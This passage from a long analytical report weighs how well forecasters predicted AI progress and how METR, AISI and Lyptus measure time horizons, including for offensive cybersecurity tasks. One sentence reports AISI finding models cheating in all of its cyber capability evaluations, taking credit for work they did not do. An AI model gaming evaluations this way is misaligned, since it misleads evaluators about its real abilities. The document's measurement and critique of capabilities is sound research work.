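| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

How bad these forecasts were depends on how closely the four outcomes are connected. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 0.2% chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' a 0.003% chance. But the same language models drove all four, so one success made the others more likely. The combined chance can be at most the smallest single probability, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. At these upper limits, the superforecasters still look badly wrong, but the experts might just have been unlucky.

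The same people expected too much from climate technology, so a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain all their errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

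The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with a simple rule that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat it, and there was no clear evidence that even their combined median beat it. This gives only some support to Schrittwieser's preference for trend lines over expert judgement. Individuals also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that move slowly.

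### Forecasts for 2025 and after

ChatGPT appeared after those forecasts, and since then many more people have paid attention to AI. The best record of what informed people expected more recently comes from a survey by the website AI Digest. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, at a time when many commentators were asking whether progress had hit a wall. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, which raised two of the starting scores. The median forecasts and outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

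| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
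| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the survey's only cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 percentage points and AI gained 47. A few dozen forecasters had explained their reasoning. Epoch AI suggests that some judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend, and that others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The second mistake was about how companies behave, so it doesn't show how well people foresee AI's abilities. With only one cybersecurity benchmark, the survey is also weak evidence that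 people underestimate AI's hacking ability in particular.

Revenue is the only quantity in the table that can grow exponentially for long, and forecasters underestimated it by almost half. They expected exponential growth, but they applied a past growth rate that no longer held. Many wrote that they had multiplied the starting figure by two or three, while revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI also found that the starting figure was out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

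AI Digest had also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Both ratings rose. OpenAI removed the persuasion category, so nobody could score forecasts about it.

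The respondents were not typical observers. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet those who expected this by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected it later. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of very rapid progress, three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They beat most others on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. But each did worst on a benchmark of other software work where they had expected too much progress, SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two.

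Forecasts of hacking ability are also hard to compare, because small changes in the rules change the results. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, also from the AI Futures Project, covered Cybench too, but allowed a model up to ten attempts at each task, with feedback, as long as it cost no more than a human. If a model solves a task one time in five and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of solving it within ten. A forecast that assumes ten attempts can therefore look far too optimistic when compared with a single-attempt score. The *Security Forecast* also defined a "hacking horizon", a 50% time horizon measured against a top team of five professionals. AISI measures against individual experts, so the two horizons aren't interchangeable.

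The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, should eventually provide better evidence, but few of its questions have come due. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts who regularly answer new questions, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The low forecasts for hard programming problems are an early sign of underestimation, but the panel's forecasts vary widely around the median. On the same question, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert predicted 33%.

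One LEAP question already has an answer. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. That counts in favour of panelists who gave high probabilities, but a single question can't show that the panel as a whole is biased, because even events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

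A sharper test will come soon. METR's best 80% horizon was about three hours in May 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours in about February 2027. All three groups that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed expect 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more to come later: superforecasters in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. Part of the gap is justified, because "eight hours or more" includes much longer tasks. But even if the typical task in that category takes 32 hours, the trend would reach that length two doublings later, in the spring of 2028. The experts and the public are therefore predicting, knowingly or not, that the trend will slow.

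Reports of expert forecasts can also contain errors. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced LEAP, it misreported a question about how fast AI would progress. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios, but the institute presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the report and the post after a reader pointed this out.

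### Predictions that ran ahead of events

The leaders of AI companies have often overestimated how fast AI would improve. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. That October, Google said that AI wrote nearly half of its code. The share has kept rising, but more slowly than Amodei predicted. This doesn't fit well with his remark in February 2026 that the exponential had gone roughly as he expected.

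Forecasts about jobs have fared worse. In 2020 the World Economic Forum predicted that automation would displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and create 97 million. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, argues that neither happened on that scale. It cites a survey for the National Bureau of Economic Research in which 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their company over three years. Employers announced roughly 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and mentioned AI in connection with about 55,000 of them.

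Defenders of such predictions say they were early, not wrong. The investors behind the State of AI Report's *Predictions* have graded their own forecasts since 2018, and say their misses were mostly about timing. Of the 57 predictions they list by topic, 30 came true, 8 came partly true and 19 failed. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody did, though spending later exceeded the forecast. Bad timing may be a small error for a patient investor, but it is the error that matters in a dispute about how fast AI is improving, because forecasters whose predictions come true late have overestimated the speed.

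In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first part of *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress, and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which is still fast by most people's standards.

METR's trial with software developers shows that people can overestimate AI even while they are using it. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning specialists predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed it had saved them 20%.

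This trial tested existing tools, so it doesn't show that anyone misjudged the rate of progress. But it weakens a common kind of evidence, professionals' reports that AI has made them much faster. METR started a second round in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more), so both ranges include no effect.

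METR thinks the second round probably understates the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because METR might require them to do those tasks by hand. If AI helps most on these tasks, the trial missed the largest time savings. Even so, the estimate for returning developers moved from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster in about a year, so the first result was out of date in 2026.

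### Schrittwieser's predictions for 2026

Schrittwieser's first dated prediction was that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours at 50% success, though with very wide error bars. At 80% success, the best model in May was still well short of eight hours. The prediction therefore came true only if a 50% success rate is enough. Neither estimate shows that a model actually worked unattended for eight hours.

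He also predicted faster progress than the trend he based his prediction on. For the horizon to go from two hours in September 2025 to eight in June 2026, it had to double twice in nine months, or once every four and a half months. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about five hours. He was right at the 50% level because progress sped up, and someone who had strictly extended the seven-month trend would have guessed too low.

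His second prediction was that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. On GDPval, the test he relied on, this happened within three months. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. If "match" means doing a professional's whole job, with its unclear instructions and missing context, GDPval can't show whether the prediction came true. The third prediction, that models will often surpass experts, isn't due until the end of 2027.

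This record is good, better than Musk's and Amodei's. But it is very short, and Schrittwieser chose the two measures himself.

### How quoting only the hits creates a pattern

Suppose forecasters are overconfident but not biased toward high or low estimates. They answer 100 questions with ranges they believe will contain the outcome 90% of the time, but only 60 outcomes fall within the ranges. Twenty land above and 20 below. A writer who collects only the 20 high outcomes has 20 true stories of experts who were surprised by AI progress, and readers will conclude that experts always underestimate it. Another writer could use the 20 low outcomes to argue that AI is all hype.

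Overconfidence of this kind is common. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers of his website thirty questions about the future of AI and found that they were too sure of their answers. Steinhardt observes that beginners usually make their ranges too narrow. The stories that circulate are also a skewed sample, because there is a date, a product and usually a press release when AI beats a forecast, but often nothing a journalist could report when it falls short. Lists of failed predictions, such as Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, have a similar weakness, because their compilers choose which statements count, and bold statements by famous people are the most likely to attract attention.

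Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP largely avoid this problem, because the organisers fixed every question before anyone knew the answer and reported the results whatever they were. Across the opening round of Steinhardt's contest, the tournament's four AI outcomes and the five benchmarks for 2025, AI did better than the median forecast on 11 of 13 questions. On two of those 11, the difference was less than 3% of the forecast. MATH and MMLU also appear twice, and the same few models produced most of the results, so the 13 questions are far fewer than 13 independent tests. The results still clearly suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress, more so in the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 than in those for 2025.

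The sizes of the errors are more misleading than their direction. A record score can't go down. When forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the best score was 6.9%, so they could have overestimated by at most 5.8 points but underestimated by as much as 87. On any benchmark where AI starts near zero, the largest errors will therefore be underestimates, even if the forecasters have no bias. Organisers tend to choose such benchmarks because questions about ones that AI has nearly mastered are less interesting.

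### The forecast revisions of late 2026

Several prominent people brought their forecasts forward in the autumn of 2026, and people now cite their statements as evidence that even insiders had underestimated AI. Patel's change is the best documented. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* predicted human-level AI "in the next decade or two". It argued that models couldn't learn on the job as people do, and that this ability might take another five to ten years to reach human level. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

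In the earlier essay, Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Progress in mathematics is mainly evidence about how quickly models are becoming impressive. Solving famous problems shows great ability on tasks with clear right answers, but it doesn't show whether AI can learn the unwritten parts of an ordinary job. This progress matters more if, as Patel now expects, the same methods will speed up AI research.

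Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also shortened his forecast. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. He said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg made headlines in November by giving a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks that people typically can, before 2028. But Legg had for more than a decade put the chance of AGI by about 2028 near one half. His new figure slightly adjusts a forecast that has held up well so far, so it is weak evidence that progress surprised him.

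Others still expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. He had earlier argued for timelines of several decades, so his forecast seems to have moved too. He disagrees with people who expect AGI soon, but mostly not about test scores. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what remains to be done.

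These revisions are weaker evidence than a scored forecast, because none of the target dates has arrived. They show that people's expectations changed, but the new expectations may also be wrong. The people revising also follow the same results and read one another, so their revisions aren't independent. A long run of revisions in one direction would be stronger evidence. A forecaster who expects to shorten a timeline next year ought to shorten it today, so good forecasts should move later about as readily as they move earlier. Forecasts do sometimes move later. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed his own estimate back towards 2030 in late 2025, a year before the others shortened theirs.

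## Measuring cyber ability by the length of tasks AI can complete

Time horizons will settle several of the forecasts described above, and most claims about how fast AI is improving at hacking also depend on them. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). AISI and Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, have since applied it to cybersecurity. Their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double range from 4.7 to 9.8 months, and METR's own range from three months to nearly seven. Much of the spread comes from choices about tasks, dates and human timings.

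### From timed experts to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with how long people take to complete 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, with some in cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes 3 seconds, while making a trading simulation run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

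Then it was the models' turn. Each one attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

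The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and draw a straight line through them. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The line through the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates enter only at this last step, so the earlier steps don't force the growth to look exponential.

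Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any single point on it. If their two-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, the estimated time horizon will be too long for every model that can attempt them, which moves the line up without making it much steeper.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Setting p to 80% in the formula and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

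An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, so if the slope β is 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours then has an 80% horizon of one hour. A shallower slope widens the gap. If β is 0.6, a model with the same 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes.

Other curves are possible. The philosopher Toby Ord supposes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. The success rate then halves each time the task length increases by the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The table compares the three curves for a model with a 50% horizon of four hours.

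| Task length | METR's curve, β = 1 | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Half-life curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% | 6% |

The curves differ most for the longest tasks, where benchmarks have the least data. So when a suite contains few tasks longer than a model's horizon, the estimate of that horizon depends partly on which curve the researchers chose.

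Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. The gap has since grown. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

Part of that gap is an artefact of failures on very easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower everywhere. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell by three hours to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The same effect can occur with any horizon, including those for hacking.

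A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour job in mind can therefore learn little from the average about whether the model would succeed at it.

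### The cyber estimates

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both the 50% and the 80% horizon. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If both estimates cover the period since late 2024, the first implies about 1.5 doublings by November and the second about 3.2 by February. For both to be right, the other 1.7 doublings would have had to happen in those three months, one every seven or eight weeks. More likely, the November estimate understated the rate of growth or covered an earlier, slower period. AISI acknowledges that its historical estimates rest on even fewer models than the current one.

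The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are harder to reconcile with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes by May 2026. But AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all six of its longest tasks, each estimated at more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six.

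Lyptus Research's study follows earlier work by Sean Peters. His *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (July 2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks, with tasks that take humans from half a second to 25 hours. He found that the 50% horizon was doubling about every five months and had reached 6 minutes for the best models at the time. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he listed the July study's weaknesses. The human times came largely from AI-assisted estimates, each model had only one attempt per task, and all the longer tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles.

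Peters went on to found Lyptus. *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, his account of the grant that helped pay for this, describes a larger study with ten security professionals. The study used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, according to *Import AI 452*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, had 50% horizons of just over three hours, above both trend lines.

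The two versions show that the estimates depend heavily on the tasks and the human times. The best 50% horizon rose from 6 minutes in mid-2025 to about 190 minutes in February 2026. Taken at face value, that is five doublings in eight months, far faster than either study's trend, so most of the jump must come from the new tasks and timings. Yet the long-run doubling time lengthened from about 5 months to 9.8, although the two studies cover nearly the same years and the newer models should have shortened it.

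METR's software series went through a similar revision in January 2026, when *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new tasks made older models look weaker and newer ones stronger. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131.

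| Series | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, 50% horizon | since 2019 | 6.4 months |
| | since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| | since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| AISI, cyber, 80% horizon | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters, cyber, 50% horizon | about 2020 to mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| Lyptus, cyber, 50% horizon | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| | since 2024 | 5.7 months |

The start date matters more than anything else in the table. On the same METR data, moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. The shorter windows also contain fewer models, so each model affects the result more. AISI checked for this by recalculating its pre-Mythos Preview trend with one model left out at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the result. The check can't detect an error that affects all the models alike, such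 as a wrong estimate of how long the tasks take.

AISI also compared its result with METR's for software, where it found that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since OpenAI's o1-preview. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because both organisations test largely the same models and METR's suite contains some cybersecurity tasks.

### Six long tasks

AISI has the least data for the most dramatic part of its series, the latest horizons. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the suite and has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. If those six suit AI unusually well, for instance because they need a lot of patient reading and little improvisation, the latest horizons are too long. The horizons could just as easily be too short, if the six tasks are harder for AI than most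 work of that length.

Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% requires failures, and Mythos Preview had none on the long tasks. The upper end of its error range is therefore very high, and AISI's data don't show whether it would succeed at tasks that take a human two days or two months. The data are much better evidence that the model beat the old trend than they are of the size of the gap.

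METR reached the same limit. Its page of current estimates warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, a notice it added on 8 May 2026, the same day as Mythos Preview. By October it had added no newer model. AISI had not published a new doubling time by late October either, though it has kept testing cyber ability. In July it compared open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with closed models on the same suite of narrow tasks and on its simulated networks. It found the open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This comparison helps in judging how fast abilities spread, but it doesn't update the trend at the frontier.

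### How many tokens a model may use

Like AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Lyptus's cap of 2 million lowers the results. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, the researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed and allowed 10 million tokens. The model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress on Lyptus's recent trend.

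Some of that gain would probably have appeared without extra tokens, because only the failed tasks got another try. If β is 1 and a model's attempts are independent, a second chance on the same budget raises a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours. Real attempts are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. A second chance therefore raises the horizon by less than it would if attempts were independent, but it probably still helps.

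A cap can distort the measured speed of progress as well as its level. AISI says recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. To illustrate with invented multipliers, suppose that lifting the cap doubles one model's horizon but multiplies by eight the horizon of a model released a year later. The later model's horizon would be 5.9 times the earlier one's with the cap and 23 times without it, so the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.6 months. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported that raising the caps does change how fast the frontier appears to move.

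AISI's figure measures how models progress when given a small, fixed number of tokens. This is still reasonable to track, because tokens cost money and an attacker with a fixed budget faces a limit too.

The tests overstate the models' ability in other ways. The tasks are self-contained and cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and nobody is defending the target. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and if the testers miss a case, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. METR faces the same problem and has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a horizon.

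These features probably affect the level more than the trend. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. No equivalent comparison exists for defended and undefended networks, and defenders, unlike software bugs, might respond to better attacks by changing tactics.

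### How long do the tasks take people?

The method relies on how long tasks take people, and for long tasks most of these times are guesses. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. After comparing its guesses with real timings where it had both, METR estimates that 80% of the guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. Even a single real timing falls within a factor of three of the true length only 80% of the time.

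Random errors in the estimates of task length mostly cancel out in the middle of the range, but not at the top. The longest estimates tend to be too high, so the best models' 50% horizons probably are too. A rough correction by METR lowers those horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Such errors could also create an apparent acceleration. Thomas Kwa's METR post *Time horizon limitations* (2026) attributes this concern to his colleague Tom Cunningham. METR estimates a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. If the tasks labelled as taking several hours really take half that time, while the one-hour tasks are labelled correctly, Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 160 minutes and the doubling time becomes 6.4 months,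 almost exactly the long-run rate.

This has happened on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which is a set of real software problems. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it using the time estimates that came with the tasks. Those estimates were too short for the easiest problems, which made weak models look weaker than they were. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the bad estimates explain at least part of the difference.

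The measured horizon also depends on which humans are timed. METR's contractors are skilled but new to the project they work on. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict. For an employer who wants to replace someone who knows the code well, an AI's horizon is therefore several times shorter than the published one. At seven months per doubling, AI would take 16 to 29 months to close that gap. Security work may have a similar gap, since a company's own administrators know things about its network that an outsider has to discover.

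METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates task length, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks. If it treated someone giving up after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six, the lengths and horizons would both rise. Kwa defends ignoring the failures by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. In the comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a reader suggests that people's performance would decline less as tasks get longer if they had better incentives.

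### METR's critics and its replies

METR's chart has attracted more criticism than the cyber series, partly because it is much better known, but most of the objections apply to both. A common objection is that the chart is based on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models moved from a one-hour horizon to four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. If those were the only tasks that counted, solving one more would raise a model's success rate from 50% to 57%, and with β at 1 its horizon would grow by a third.

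Kwa largely concedes the point for individual models. He cites an original estimate for Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and says he can't tell whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last. But he stands by the long-run slope, because horizons have grown by a factor of thousands, and an error of a factor of two or three in any one of them hardly changes it. METR's larger task suite narrowed Opus 4.5's range somewhat, lowering the upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

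METR could in principle keep adding longer tasks, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* urges. A reply to that post explains that this is hard because building and timing the existing tasks took several researcher-years, and the effort rises steeply with task length. The results would also mean less, since most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours involve other people or depend on things outside the task.

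The choice of tasks in the suite can change a model's measured horizon even when the number of tasks makes little difference. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. When METR recalculated the horizons without these tasks, most 50% horizons changed little, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that reward optimisation. Opus 4.6 is generally good at such tasks, which could explain the drop without any training on the public ones, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

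The 80% horizon is more contentious. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high, because they describe a task of typical difficulty and ignore how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's own tests point the other way, since other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizon for recent models by as much as 100%. Kwa calls the 80% horizon something of an afterthought, and admits that his two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the range separately. This matters for cybersecurity because AISI's headline series uses the 80% horizon. An error in the horizon changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks as models improve.

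A deeper objection is that the time a task takes humans may not measure its difficulty for AI at all. Kwa mentions one case he can't explain. On OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, the price of a freelance programming job had no relation to whether a model could do it, though the price ought to reflect the hours the job takes. On METR's own tasks, human time is strongly related to model success, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found the relationship is flat.

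Nguyen and Fithian also tried to separate each model's ability from the time scale by estimating it from the model's successes and failures, allowing a more flexible relationship between a task's difficulty and how long it takes humans. Once rescaled, these abilities followed METR's published horizons almost exactly. This match supports the steadiness of METR's trend, since the trend holds despite the flaw they found in the time scale. The match doesn't confirm the doubling time, because they could choose the slope when rescaling.

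### Direction, pace and acceleration

The three findings depend on the human times to different degrees. METR's series runs from GPT-2's 2 seconds in February 2019 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, which is about 14.4 doublings in 84 months, or one every 5.8 months. If the longest tasks take only a quarter of their labelled time, two of those doublings disappear and the doubling time becomes 6.8 months. AISI's trend covers only about 15 months and 3.2 doublings, so the same fourfold error would lengthen its doubling time from 4.7 months to more than 12, and a twofold error would lengthen it to nearly 7.

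The length of the cyber tasks AI can complete has grown so much that no plausible mistake in timing, curve-fitting or choice of tasks could account for all of the growth. Models now solve nearly every task in suites that earlier models mostly failed.

The data also support a rough estimate of the pace. Estimates of the doubling time for software since 2019 are all close to six or seven months. For cybersecurity, the estimate is about five or six months for the period since 2024, and anywhere from five to nearly ten months over the longer record, depending on the version of Peters's study. AISI summarizes the doubling time as "months, not years", which is about as precise as the cyber data allow. That is reliable enough for planning next year's security budget, but not for predicting whether a given ability will arrive in 2027 or 2029.

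Acceleration is the least certain of the three, but the evidence for some speeding-up around 2024 is fairly good. Lyptus's two figures imply that its cyber horizon doubled about every 14 months before 2024. Bad time estimates could explain all of the later speed-up only if the long tasks took, on average, about a sixth of their labelled time. Single estimates can be that wrong, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them were wrong in the same direction. METR's data show a similar change, and *METR Time Horizons* puts software progress at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, and predicts that the pace will slow once developers devote a large share of their compute to it.

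The statistical counter-evidence comes from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which found that a constant doubling time and a steadily shrinking one fit METR's data equally well. The two differ mainly in their forecasts. The horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if the doubling time is constant, but could do so as early as mid-2028 if it is shrinking. A one-off change of speed around 2024 is compatible with either.

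The horizon series can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026, because the models came close to completing all of its tasks. A different test, in which models must answer without first writing out their reasoning, gives slight evidence that it did. Using data up to April 2026, the test's developers had predicted that horizons on it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The estimate is imprecise because GPT-6 Astra also came close to solving the whole suite.

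## Exploit benchmarks and simulated company networks

By the spring of 2026 the best models could complete almost every hacking task that AISI had timed, so the evidence on later progress comes from exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges, which don't yield a time horizon. Models improved a great deal on both during 2026, and evaluators repeatedly had to replace the tests.

### What the benchmarks ask

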